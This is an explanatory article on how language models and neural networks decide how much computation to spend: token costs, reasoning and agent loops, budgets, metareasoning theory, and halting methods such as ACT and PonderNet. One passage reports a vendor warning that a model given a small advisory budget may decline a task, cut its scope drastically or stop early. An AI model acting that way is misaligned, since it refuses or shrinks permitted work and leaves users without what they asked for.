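# Models that decide how much computation to spend: adaptive reasoning effort and subagent spawning

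## What is being spent, and who decides

A large language model writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. In September 2024, OpenAI released a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, and other developers followed. The length of this reasoning varies by request. Current models also call tools such as a web search or a command line, and some start other agents or launch jobs that run for hours. Users and developers set limits, but within them the model's output determines how much work it does.

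How does letting a model choose how much computation to use affect the cost of an answer? How does it affect measured capability, since the same model can score higher or lower depending on how long it works? And to what extent can an overseer (the person or organisation responsible for the system) still limit the total computation and check how the model used it?

### Tokens and what each one costs

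A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, such as a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. Vendors usually count and bill a model's work in tokens. OpenAI estimates that one token is roughly four characters of English text and that 100 tokens are about 75 words. How text is split into tokens depends on spelling, capitalization and spaces, and the ratio of tokens to words differs in other languages.

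*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding tool, describes how a model generates a reply. Software turns the prompt into a row of integers, one per token. The model runs them through its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the code fragment "const x = await", the token "fetch" gets a high probability and "banana" almost none. The system picks a likely token, appends it to the row and runs the computation again. A 200-token reply therefore takes 200 passes through the weights, which must run one after another because each prediction depends on the token before it.

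Inference is the use of a model after training, and inference compute is the computation needed to run the model on a task. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) estimates it with a common rule of thumb: a model with P weights performs about 2P arithmetic operations per token. A model with 70 billion weights then needs 140 billion operations for one token and 28 trillion for a 200-token reply. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to about 2.8 quadrillion, about a hundred times as much for a visible reply of the same length.

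The rule of thumb leaves out attention, the step in which the network relates the current token to all the earlier ones. *Dripper* (2025), a paper on extracting text from web pages, gives a fuller count. With L layers, an internal width of d and n tokens already in the context, the next token takes about 24Ld² + 4Ldn operations. Only the second term grows with the context. The two terms are equal at n = 6d, which is about 49,000 tokens for a width of 8,192. A short chat stays far below that length, but an agent that has read a few dozen files may approach or exceed it, and a plain count of tokens then noticeably understates the computation.

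Generation would take more computation without a cache. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) divides generation into a "prefill" pass, which processes the prompt once and stores the intermediate results, and a "decode" phase, which uses the stored results to add one token per step. Hallie's description of a model that re-reads the whole row at each step is a simplification, because each new token needs a full pass through the network but earlier tokens do not go through it again.

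### Reasoning models and agent loops

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets three conditions for calling something a reasoning model. The model must take in and produce language. It must have had significant training in using more than one pass before its final output, and must be able to do better by using more passes. The extra computation must leave an artifact, such as a written chain of thought. An ordinary 200-token reply also takes many passes, but those passes produce the answer itself. Reasoning tokens are the text that a model generates to work on a problem before or between its visible answers and actions.

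The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) compares how models with and without reasoning answer a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. The model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then justifies it line by line. The reasoning model works through the clues, tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. Each candidate it writes down becomes input to later passes, which can compare it with the others. This single example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it helps. The report also notes that reasoning systems sometimes fail by producing irrelevant or repetitive chains of thought.

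Reasoning tokens can make up most of the bill. OpenAI says a response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, and it charges for them as output even though its API does not show them. A sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists 348 output tokens, 312 of them for thinking, so the customer pays for about ten output tokens for each one in the answer.

An agent is a model that uses tools to work towards a goal, inside software that runs it repeatedly. Developers call the software scaffolding and the cycle the agent loop. The model writes a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its arguments. The scaffolding executes the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a reply with no tool call.

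Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a user asking a model for a security audit of a code repository. The model generates 5,000 tokens of thinking and a command that lists the software's dependencies, and the command returns 2,800 tokens. It then generates 4,000 tokens of thinking and a search for a risky function, which returns 1,200 tokens. Finally, it writes a 6,000-token report and stops. The total is 19,000 tokens, of which the model generated 15,000 and read 4,000. The user's one-sentence request didn't specify how many tool calls to make.

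### Depth, width and duration

A system can spend more computation on a task by extending a single line of reasoning (depth), running more attempts or agents in parallel (width), or continuing to work for hours or days (duration).

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes depth from width precisely. It treats all the texts a model could write as a tree that branches at every token. A method that scales depth has at most one unfinished path at a time, and extra computation lengthens, revises or ends that path. A method that scales width completes several paths and then combines them into one output using a rule called a reducer, such as a majority vote over the final answers. Search methods fall between the two. They score unfinished paths, extend the promising ones and drop the rest.

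Depth and width fail in different ways. On a single path, an early misconception persists unless the model later corrects it. Separate attempts start afresh, but the reducer then has to pick the right one. If it relies on an imperfect score, more attempts give it more chances to pick a wrong answer that scores well. For this reason, Hariri and colleagues warn against treating all such methods as interchangeable uses of one "budget".

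*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compares ways of using 16,000 tokens on a problem and finds that they can give quite different results. Parallel lines of reasoning gave about 22% more accuracy than a single line that the experimenters extended by inserting prompts to wait and think more. For one small model, extending a single line from 385 tokens to 16,000 on school-level maths lowered accuracy by 11.8%. These results do not establish that parallel reasoning is better than longer reasoning in general, because the models were small open ones from 2025, and pushing a model past the point where it would have stopped is different from training it to reason at length.

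Ten attempts of 5,000 tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 50,000, but the single long attempt takes about ten times as long if the ten shorter ones can run simultaneously. By *Dripper*'s formula, it also needs about ten times as much attention computation over the generated text, because that computation grows with the square of the text's length. A model can do its own work in parallel by starting subagents, which are further agents that each take part of the task and return a result.

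Duration is partly independent of both. Suppose an agent checks on a software build every ten minutes and uses 500 tokens each time. In a day it uses 72,000 tokens, which a reasoning model might use in one attempt at a hard proof. The bills may be similar, but the agent is still acting long after the person who started it has moved on to other work.

### Who decides

"The model decides" has a mechanical meaning here and doesn't imply intention. *What Does a Token Cost?* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes generation as ending when the model emits an end token or the text reaches a prescribed maximum length. A model decides to stop when it emits the end token, and it decides to use a tool when it emits a tool call instead.

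At one end of the range, every input gets a fixed amount of computation, so nobody decides case by case. A spam filter that answers with a single token, yes or no, generates that one token for both an obvious fraud and a borderline invoice. Within a longer text, an ordinary model also uses the same amount of computation on every token (attention aside), however easy the token is to predict. Du and colleagues measured how much of this work a smaller model could have done. They took correct answers by a model with 72 billion weights and had smaller models predict each next token. One with half a billion weights predicted 92–95% of them correctly on tests of maths and coding. When they assigned each token to the smallest model that could predict it, the tenth of the tokens that needed the most computation accounted for 64–80% of the total.

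The waste is harder to recover than those figures suggest, because the small model had the correct preceding text each time. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points when the small model had to write 64 tokens on its own before the large model took over again, and by 54 points when it wrote the whole answer.

A person can make the choice instead, for example by picking a low effort setting to translate two hundred product labels and a high one to check a contract. Such settings leave the model some latitude, which has grown over time. Developers who wanted extended reasoning from older Claude models, Anthropic's main product line, had to specify a number of thinking tokens. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which sells access to Claude models, Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error for such a request and supports only the adaptive mode, in which the model decides whether to think and how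 much.

The decision can also come from a router, a separate piece of software that sends each request to one model or another. A shop's help desk might route "when do you open?" to a small model and a disputed bill to a large one. This kind of router chooses a model before any of the work has shown how hard the request is. Other routers switch models partway through an answer. Du and colleagues tested one that had advance information about which tokens the smallest model would get right. On 500 maths problems it reached 69.6% accuracy at a projected 5.12 seconds, against 68.4% and 7.59 seconds for the best router that relied on the model's confidence. No real router has that information, so the gap is an estimate of how much these routers could improve.

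In the remaining cases the model itself decides, which *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls internal scaling. The model may decide within a hard limit. For example, a homework app might let a model use up to 4,000 tokens per question. The model writes 300 for a fraction and 3,000 for a proof, and the software stops it if it has not finished by 4,000. In the security audit above, the limit on the whole job is only advisory. The developer states a budget of 100,000 tokens and the model uses 19,000, but no mechanism would have stopped the job if it had gone over budget.

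Deployments tend to combine these arrangements. One request can pass through a router and carry a person's effort setting, and the model then decides how much computation to use within those limits, up to a cap.

### Hard limits, targets and advisory limits

A hard limit is enforced by software outside the model, which stops the work when the limit is reached, whatever the model does. A target is an amount the model aims for, though it may use more or less. An advisory limit is a maximum stated to the model that works only if the model keeps to it, and finishing well below it is not a failure. Vendors use these terms inconsistently (Anthropic's page describes its task budget as both an advisory cap and a target), so it is safer to check what happens when usage reaches the stated amount.

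Take a request from that page, "Review the codebase and propose a refactor plan", and attach the number 64,000 to it in three ways.

| 64,000 as | What it counts | What happens at 64,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit: maximum output tokens | Everything the model generates in one request | The software cuts the response off, in mid-sentence if need be |
| Target: thinking budget on an older model | Reasoning tokens | Nothing; the model may have stopped well short, or may go on |
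| Advisory limit: task budget | Generated text and tool results over the whole agent loop | The model has seen a countdown and should be finishing, but can go on |

The original request sets a task budget of 64,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. Only the maximum output is enforced, and it applies separately to each request in the loop. An audit that took three requests, like the one above, could generate 384,000 tokens without exceeding an enforced limit. To limit the whole job, the developer has to count tokens or requests in the loop itself.

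How closely models follow a stated amount has to be measured. AWS's *Extended thinking* calls the thinking budget "a target rather than a strict limit" and says that use varies with the task. The models in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) all wrote more when the request specified a larger budget, though not necessarily in proportion.

A hard token limit is exact, but it can stop a model before it answers. One of OpenAI's sample requests asks for a summary of about 80 words, or roughly 107 tokens, and caps the output at 120 tokens. The sample names a reasoning model, and reasoning tokens count towards the cap, so the model could use all 120 before the first visible word, and the customer would pay for an empty reply. OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together. A developer with access to the decoding software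 can cut off the reasoning alone. In the method that *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls budget forcing, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking stage, and the model then gives its best answer so far. The same method can enforce a minimum by suppressing the marker and optionally adding the word "Wait".

An advisory limit can change what a model does long before the model nears it. Anthropic warns that a model given a budget of 20,000 tokens for a coding task of several hours may decline the task, drastically reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result. With only a hard limit of 20,000 tokens and no stated budget, the model would start the same task and be cut off when it reached the limit.

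## When more computation is worth its price

A system that may use up to 64,000 tokens on a request still needs a way to decide how many it should use. Economists and computer scientists worked on that problem decades before language models existed. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people and organisations usually cannot find the best option because they lack the information and computing capacity to compare them all, a condition he called bounded rationality. Instead, he said, they "satisfice" by setting a standard for what is good enough and taking the first option that meets it.

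Satisficing supplies a simple halting rule, such as having a system stop computing and answer as soon as it is 80% sure. In 1987 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, objected that such shortcuts can fall far short of a fuller analysis, especially when the stakes are high. He kept decision theory, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility (a numerical measure of how good an outcome is), but also took into account the time and computation that reasoning uses. He took the idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who had distinguished "type I" rationality, which ignores the time and effort of reasoning, from "type II", which includes them.

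### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write in essentially this form:

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ E(U(a) | b′) − maxₐ E(U(a) | b) ] − cost(c)

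Here b is the system's current belief, c is a computation it could perform, b′ is its belief afterwards, and U(a) is the utility of action a. The outer E averages over the beliefs that c might produce. The value of a computation is the expected utility of the best action after it, minus the expected utility of the best action now, minus the cost of the computation. The system keeps performing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then acts.

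A computation has no benefit if none of its possible results would change the action, so its benefit depends on the other options available. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives a case with three options. Option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and C has a known value. Checking the true value of A or B reduces the payoff by 0.2. If C is worth 0, the best choice is B, which averages 1. Checking B is then pointless, because even at 0.25 it beats the other two. Checking A gains 0.25 on average before the reduction, because half the time it reveals an option worth 1.5. If C is worth 1, however, checking B gains 0.375 on average before the reduction, because C is now a better choice when B turns out to be worth 0.25.

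Suppose a language model earns 10 points for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and loses 0.5 points for each block of reasoning. Its chance of being right is 0.70 without reasoning, 0.78 after one block and 0.81 after two. The first block adds 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 expected points, so its value of computation is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The second adds only 0.3, so its value is −0.2, and the model should stop after one block. The net expected score is 7.0 with no reasoning, 7.3 with one block and 7.1 with two.

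Two blocks are still better than none, so a developer who compares only those two settings would wrongly conclude that both blocks are worth using. The best amount also depends on how much a right answer is worth. If it is worth 5, the first block adds only 0.4, which is too little to justify using it, so the model should answer at once. If it is worth 20, the second block adds 0.6 and is worth using too. A system that stops when it is 80% sure would use both blocks in all these cases.

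### Looking one block ahead

This calculation treats each block as if it were the last, which Russell and Wefald call the single-step assumption. It fails when a block helps only in combination with a later one. Suppose the first block sets up a proof and leaves the chance of a right answer at 0.70, while the second completes the proof and raises the chance to 0.90. The calculation gives 7.0 − 0.5 = 6.5 for running the first block and 7.0 for answering at once, so the model answers. Running both blocks would give 9.0 − 1.0 = 8.0.

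The same thing can happen when every block is equally informative. Suppose the model gives answer A a 0.70 chance and answer B a 0.30 chance, and it can run independent checks that point to the right answer 70% of the time, each of which deducts 0.5 from its score. The first check on its own has a value of −0.5, because even a result in favour of B only brings the answers level and gives the model no reason to switch. Once the answers are level, another check raises the chance of being right from 0.50 to 0.70, which is worth 2 before the deduction. The best plan is to keep checking until one answer reaches about 0.84. This takes about 2.4 checks on average and yields about 7.2 after deductions, against 7.0 for answering at once. The gain would be smaller for a model that rereads its own work, because one misconception can skew every check.

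This plan has no fixed maximum number of checks, since their results can keep cancelling each other out. But Hay and colleagues prove that under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the gain from learning the truth outright, divided by the cost of one computation. In the example that is 3 / 0.5 = 6. They also prove that whenever the one-step rule calls for more computation, so does the best policy. The one-step rule can therefore stop too early, but it never continues when it should stop.

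### Deciding how long to think also takes thought

Working out the value of a block of reasoning also takes computation. A system could first consider whether that computation is worthwhile, then whether considering it is worthwhile, and so on without end. Even the first level can take enough computation to matter. In the example with the 0.70, 0.78 and 0.81 chances, choosing the best number of blocks gains 0.3 over answering at once. If making that choice takes 0.4 worth of computation, the model would do better to answer immediately.

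One reply is to use a rule that takes so little computation that nobody needs to deliberate about using it, even if it is sometimes wrong. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), concede that the single-step assumption is "untenable in general", but they built a program on it for the board game Othello. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions. Most recent studies make similar compromises. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), they use greedy or approximate solutions or restrict themselves to small problems.

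Another reply is to do the heavy computation in advance. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, suggest analysing the problem offline and storing the resulting policy when real-time analysis would take too much computation. Training can do this for a language model. The developer trains the model once to learn when to stop, and at run time the decision is just another token prediction.

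These replies end the regress but don't show that the resulting rule is the best possible. Horvitz acknowledged in 1987 that optimal behaviour under limited resources may not be well defined, partly because another level of metareasoning might change the decision. A rule fixed in advance also depends on the problems its designers expected and may do badly on others.

### Estimating a gain before it arrives

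A system has to estimate what a computation will add before performing it. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman give a medical example. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, delaying treatment could lead to cardiac arrest, but putting her on a ventilator unnecessarily could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. A program calculates the probability of respiratory failure by gradually tightening an upper and a lower bound on it.

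The program can predict roughly how quickly the bounds will narrow, though not what the final probability will be. In a typical run on a computer of the time, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. Suppose the doctors should use the ventilator if the probability is above 0.3, and the gap after 72 seconds is about 0.25. If the bounds are 0.5 and 0.75, the doctors should use the ventilator whatever the final probability is, so more computation has no value. If they are 0.2 and 0.45, another 36 seconds might settle the decision, and the program has to weigh that chance against the harm of waiting.

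A system can thus use past runs to estimate what further computation will achieve. Russell and Wefald's book also relies on statistics from earlier computations, according to Yaxin Liu's notes on it, *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (1999). The quality of these estimates depends on how closely new problems resemble old ones, and a language model's reasoning progresses less regularly than bounds that can only tighten.

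The difficulty largely disappears if software can check each answer. The method in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) compares responses with the known correct answer and stops working on a question once one matches. This works on a benchmark, but users usually don't have the correct answer to compare against.

### Whose cost enters the sum

The examples so far assume that one person receives the answer and pays for the reasoning. Horvitz counts the disadvantages of computation for whoever relies on it, such as a physician who has to wait for a recommendation or cannot follow the reasons for it. With a language model, the user who waits, the customer who pays for the tokens and the provider that runs the hardware may be three different parties.

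The best stopping point for the decider depends on which of these costs and benefits fall to the decider. Suppose the earlier example has a third block, which raises the chance of a right answer from 0.81 to 0.811. The last column of the table gives the full value of the answer minus the full cost of the reasoning, no matter who bears that cost.

| Decider | Worth of a right answer to the decider | Cost of a block to the decider | Blocks chosen | Net value overall |
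|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the answer and pays | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 7.30 |
| Receives the answer but does not pay | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6.61 |
| Pays but receives a fifth of the benefit | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 7.00 |

A decider who doesn't pay for computation uses every block that helps at all, and the overall result, counting the price of the computation, is worse than if the model had not reasoned. A subscriber on a flat fee may be in this position. The company selling the subscription may be closer to the last row, where it pays for the computation but gets little of the benefit, so it has a reason to stop too early. A provider that charges a profitable price per token has the opposite incentive, because it earns money on every extra block.

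Because the model doesn't pay for the tokens it uses, a price per token affects its output only if the developer builds that price into training or someone states it in the prompt. Whoever sets the price also decides whose costs it includes.

### Training a model on the value of its reasoning

De Sabbata and colleagues built a price per token into training. Their score for a chain of thought z, written in response to a question x with the correct answer y, is

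R = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − γ · l(z)

The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The last term subtracts γ = 0.1 for each of the chain's l(z) tokens. With natural logarithms, a chain ten tokens longer than another has to make the correct answer about 2.7 times as likely as the shorter chain does to get the same score. Networks that learn when to stop use a similar penalty, called the ponder cost, and length rewards for reasoning models follow the same idea.

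The model wrote four chains for each question. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the chains that scored above the average for their question, and repeated this for five rounds. The training questions covered school science, common sense, school maths and logic. Since log p(y | x) is the same for all four chains, it cancels when the method compares them. The model thus learns to prefer the more efficient of its own chains, and the method compares reasoning with answering at once only if one of the chains is nearly empty. The score uses the correct answer, so it measures the gain in hindsight. The model has to learn from these scores to predict when reasoning will help on new questions.

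The main comparison was with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on reasoning chains that lead to correct answers, whatever their length. The researchers tested two of Meta's Llama models. The one with 3 billion weights used 171 tokens per question, 23% fewer than the 223 with STaR, and its accuracy was 50.1% against 47.4%. The one with 8 billion weights used 146 tokens, 32% fewer than the 215 with STaR, and its accuracy was 63.5% against 61.9%. The accuracy gains are within the margins of error, so the result is better read as equal accuracy for fewer tokens.

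A model could save tokens by writing less on every question, without adapting to difficulty. To check for this, De Sabbata and colleagues counted a question as easy if the model could answer it without reasoning. With the new reward, the smaller model's chains were 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% with STaR. For the larger model, the difference was 36% with both methods, so the new reward shortened its chains without making their length more responsive to difficulty.

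The savings carried over to a broad knowledge test outside the training data, where the smaller model scored higher than STaR (29.5% against 27.0%) but the larger one scored lower (36.4% against 40.2%). The experiments did not cover agents, and De Sabbata and colleagues note that an agent's reward would have to account for the resources its tool calls use.

### Predicting recovery instead of measuring confidence

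Many stopping methods use the model's current confidence. They generate several answers and stop when enough of them agree, which is a form of satisficing. Wang, Tsang and Qian (2026), in *AERA*, argue that this is the wrong signal. The value of more computation depends on whether it would improve the answers, which current confidence doesn't measure. If a question is beyond the model, its answers may never agree, and a rule based on agreement will keep generating more with no benefit.

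Wang and colleagues studied a model that generates up to 128 answers per question and combines them into one. For each of the 198 difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond, they recorded whether the combined answer was right after 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 answers, which gave 792 steps from one count to the next. In 42 of these steps a wrong answer became right, and in 14 a right answer became wrong. In the other 736 the extra answers did not change whether the combined answer was right, and in 486 of those it was wrong both before and after.

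Agreement, the share of answers that backed the leading one, sometimes moved in the wrong direction. It grew in 6 of the 14 steps where a right answer became wrong, but it fell in only 4 of the 42 steps where a wrong answer became right, so it is an imperfect signal that still has some use.

AERA is a small neural network, separate from the language model, that decides at each checkpoint whether to generate more answers. Its inputs include how far the answers agree, how that agreement has changed and how much computation the system has used. In training, its target compares the present checkpoint with later ones:

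ΔU = (later correctness − present correctness) − λ · (extra cost / maximum cost)

The network learns to predict whether ΔU will be positive at any later checkpoint. Because correctness is either 0 or 1 and λ is below 1, this happens exactly when the system recovers, meaning that its present answer is wrong and a later one will be right. The penalty for computation therefore does not affect the training labels. The system instead accounts for computation by continuing only when the predicted chance of recovery exceeds a threshold. The experiments test whether a network can predict recovery, not the full trade-off between gains in correctness and added computation.

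In a test on 300 school maths questions, AERA reached 92.61% accuracy with 96% fewer generated tokens than using all 128 answers, which reached 93.01%. A fixed rule could have achieved most of that saving, since always stopping at four answers gave 92.47% accuracy and AERA stopped there on 283 of the 300 questions.

On GPQA Diamond, a harder test, AERA scored 38.4% with an average of 34 answers per question. Accuracy fell to 33.9% when the researchers shuffled its stopping points among the questions, so it matters which questions get the extra answers. But accuracy was 37.8% when every question got 32 answers, and the test has so few questions that AERA's advantage over this even split could be chance. A rule that stops once the leading answer is far enough ahead scored 39.0% but used 82 answers per question. Wang and colleagues chose AERA's threshold for these figures after seeing the results.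 When they set thresholds in advance on separate questions, the agreement rule did better overall on GPQA.

AERA's clearest advantage was on 16 GPQA questions where a right answer became wrong as sampling continued. It scored 69% on them with 17 answers per question, while the agreement rule scored 37% with 110 answers per question. Wang and colleagues could identify these questions only in hindsight, and they claim that AERA is better on such cases, not in general.

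## Networks that learn when to stop: adaptive computation time

AERA works from outside the language model, using answers the model has already finished. An older line of research builds the halting rule into the network, so the network can run more steps on a hard input before it produces any output. This research began with *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016), and parts of its method are still in use.

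Graves worked with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a state, a list of numbers that carries information forward from earlier items. An ordinary recurrent network updates its state once per item, so the experimenter fixes the amount of computation in advance. With adaptive computation time (ACT), the network can update its state several times on one item, and it learns during training how many updates to make.

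### Halting values, remainder and ponder cost

Each update on an item uses the same weights, and an extra input marks whether the item is new or a repeat. After each update, the network computes a provisional output, and a small added component, the halting unit, converts the network's state into a halting value between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first step where the halting values add up to at least 1 − ε. Graves set the constant ε to 0.01, so the network can stop after one step if the first halting value is at least 0.99. Without ε, every item would need at least two steps.

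Take halting values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7:

| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The total passes 0.99 at step 3, so the network stops there. The output is a weighted average of the three provisional outputs. The weights must add up to 1, so the method replaces the last halting value with the remainder left by the first two, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the provisional outputs were 2, 4 and 9, the final output would be 0.2 + 1.2 + 5.4 = 6.8. The network averages its states in the same way and carries the result to the next item.

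Without any charge for steps, training would push the network to run for as long as possible, because extra steps help it avoid errors. Graves therefore added a charge to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The ponder cost of an item is the number of steps plus the remainder, here 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. The full loss is

loss = prediction error + τ · (sum of the ponder costs)

where τ is the price of a step in units of prediction error. At τ = 0.01, this item adds 0.036.

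The ponder cost includes the remainder because training makes small adjustments, which usually leave the number of steps unchanged. If the second halting value rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the network still takes three steps, but the remainder falls to 0.4 and the ponder cost to 3.4. Training to reduce the ponder cost therefore raises the earlier halting values, which makes an earlier stop more likely, as *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) explains. Once the second value reaches 0.89, the first two add up to 0.99, and the network stops at step 2 with a remainder of 0.9 and a cost of 2.9.

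The resulting rule resembles the value of computation. To a first approximation, training raises an earlier step's halting value if shifting a little weight from the last step to that one would increase the prediction error by less than τ. The rule compares only steps the network has run, so it doesn't estimate what one more step would have added.

Graves also reports the result of penalizing the expected number of steps instead, with each halting value treated as a probability of stopping. The networks learned to keep this penalty low while still running many steps. They set the first value just below the threshold, kept the next ones at zero, and stopped much later. With values of 0.98, then eight zeros, then 1, the expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, although the network runs ten. Graves's own formula would give 10.02. The last output has a weight of only 0.02, but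 the networks made its numbers large enough to dominate the average.

### What Graves's tasks showed

Graves trained 20 networks at each setting of τ on four artificial tasks and one text task. In the parity task, the network received 64 numbers at once, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and had to report whether the number of 1s was odd. Without ACT, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and τ at 0.03 or below, the average error rate was under 5%, and in the more successful networks the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of non-zero entries.

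That comparison overstates the benefit of adaptivity. Without ACT, the parity network had a single hidden layer and only one step to answer, so the gain may come largely from the extra steps. A fairer test would compare ACT with a network that always takes a fixed number of steps, such as five.

ACT cut error from about 20% to almost nothing on a task that chained up to ten logical operations per input. Networks with ACT also learned to add numbers of up to five digits without error, and the most efficient used about one step per digit. Sorting up to 15 numbers was harder. Error fell from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation.

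Results depended heavily on τ, except in the addition task, where every setting worked. In the logic task, a high τ reduced the network to one step per input, so it behaved as if it had no ACT. At low values of τ, networks that solved the parity task varied widely in how many steps they took. Graves saw no obvious way to choose τ, but suggested that a more principled choice should be possible when errors and computation can be measured in a common unit, such as money.

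In the text task, the network predicted Wikipedia articles one character at a time, and ACT barely changed its accuracy. The network took extra steps at spaces between words and still more at commas and full stops, but none over random ID numbers, although those were very hard to predict. More computation cannot improve a guess at a random digit, so a rule that added steps wherever the model was uncertain would have wasted them there.

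### From recurrent networks to transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which pass every token once through a fixed stack of different layers. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the stack with one block of layers that runs repeatedly, and applied ACT separately to each position in the text. When a position halts, the model copies that position's state forward unchanged until the others have finished.

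On bAbI, a set of 20 types of question about short stories, the model averaged 2.3 steps per position when an answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from repeating the block. With one model trained on all 20 types, error was 22.1% for a standard transformer, 0.47% for the repeated block without adaptive halting and 0.29% with it. Halting made machine translation slightly worse. Later versions of the Universal Transformer often left ACT out, according to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026).

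*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) keeps the halting unit but treats each of its values as the probability of stopping at that step if the network has not stopped already. Values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 then give a 10% chance of stopping at step 1, 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% at step 2 and 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 44.1% at step 3, with an 18.9% chance of continuing past step 3. In use, the network randomly decides whether to stop at each step, using these probabilities, and returns the output of the step where it stops, without averaging across steps. Training scores each step's output separately and weights each score by the overall chance of stopping there.

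PonderNet also replaces τ with a prior, a preset distribution of stopping times, and penalises the network for departing from it. Developers can set the prior by choosing a typical number of steps, which is easier than deciding how much error an extra step is worth. On the parity task, a network trained with a prior averaging ten steps still learned to stop after about three, and training failed only with a prior of about one step. When Banino and colleagues ran ACT on the same task, it succeeded at only a few settings of τ, and results varied greatly between runs.

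They then trained both methods on inputs with up to 48 non-zero entries and tested them on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost always right and increased its steps from about three to five, while ACT did no better than chance. In the binary-addition experiments of *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), however, PonderNet-style halting was sensitive to the order of the training data and often ended up stopping at nearly the same step every time. Training the halting rule by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries different stopping points and learns from the resulting reward, was more stable.

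### A fixed total shared among tokens

In all these designs, the total computation depends on the input, which makes it hard to plan hardware. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, fixed the total, so the network learns only how to divide it among tokens. Before a block of layers runs, a router scores every token. The block processes a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens, and the others skip it unchanged.

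The best version restricted every other block to an eighth of the tokens. In a text of 2,048 tokens, 256 went through each restricted block and the rest skipped it. Since attention compares tokens with one another, the block made only a sixty-fourth as many comparisons. A 220-million-weight model of this kind slightly outperformed a standard model of the same size trained with the same amount of computation, and each training step was more than 60% faster. Choosing the tokens at random gave drastically worse results, so the savings depend on the router. In a preliminary analysis, the model tended to be less certain of its next prediction at tokens that passed through more blocks.

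When the model generates text, it can't tell whether a token is among the top 256, because that depends on the scores of later tokens, which do not exist yet. Raposo and colleagues trained the model to predict from the current token whether it would be selected, and these predictions were right more than 97% of the time. Each token is then selected based on its own score alone, so total computation is close to the planned amount but no longer exactly fixed.

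Some mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, also vary how much computation each token gets. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, LongCat-Flash, in which some sub-networks do nothing, so tokens sent to them need less computation. According to the survey, limiting only the long-term average computation can still allow short bursts of heavier use.

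Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Recursions*, combined routing with a repeated block and tested two ways of dividing the passes among tokens. In one, the router picks a fixed share of the tokens to continue after each pass. With three passes, for example, all tokens take the first, two-thirds take the second and one-third take the third, for an average of two passes per token. In the other, the router assigns each token a number of passes at the start. Fixed shares gave 42.6% average accuracy on six standard tests, against 40.0% for individual assignment. Models with individual assignment had trouble balancing the load, even though their training penalised imbalance.

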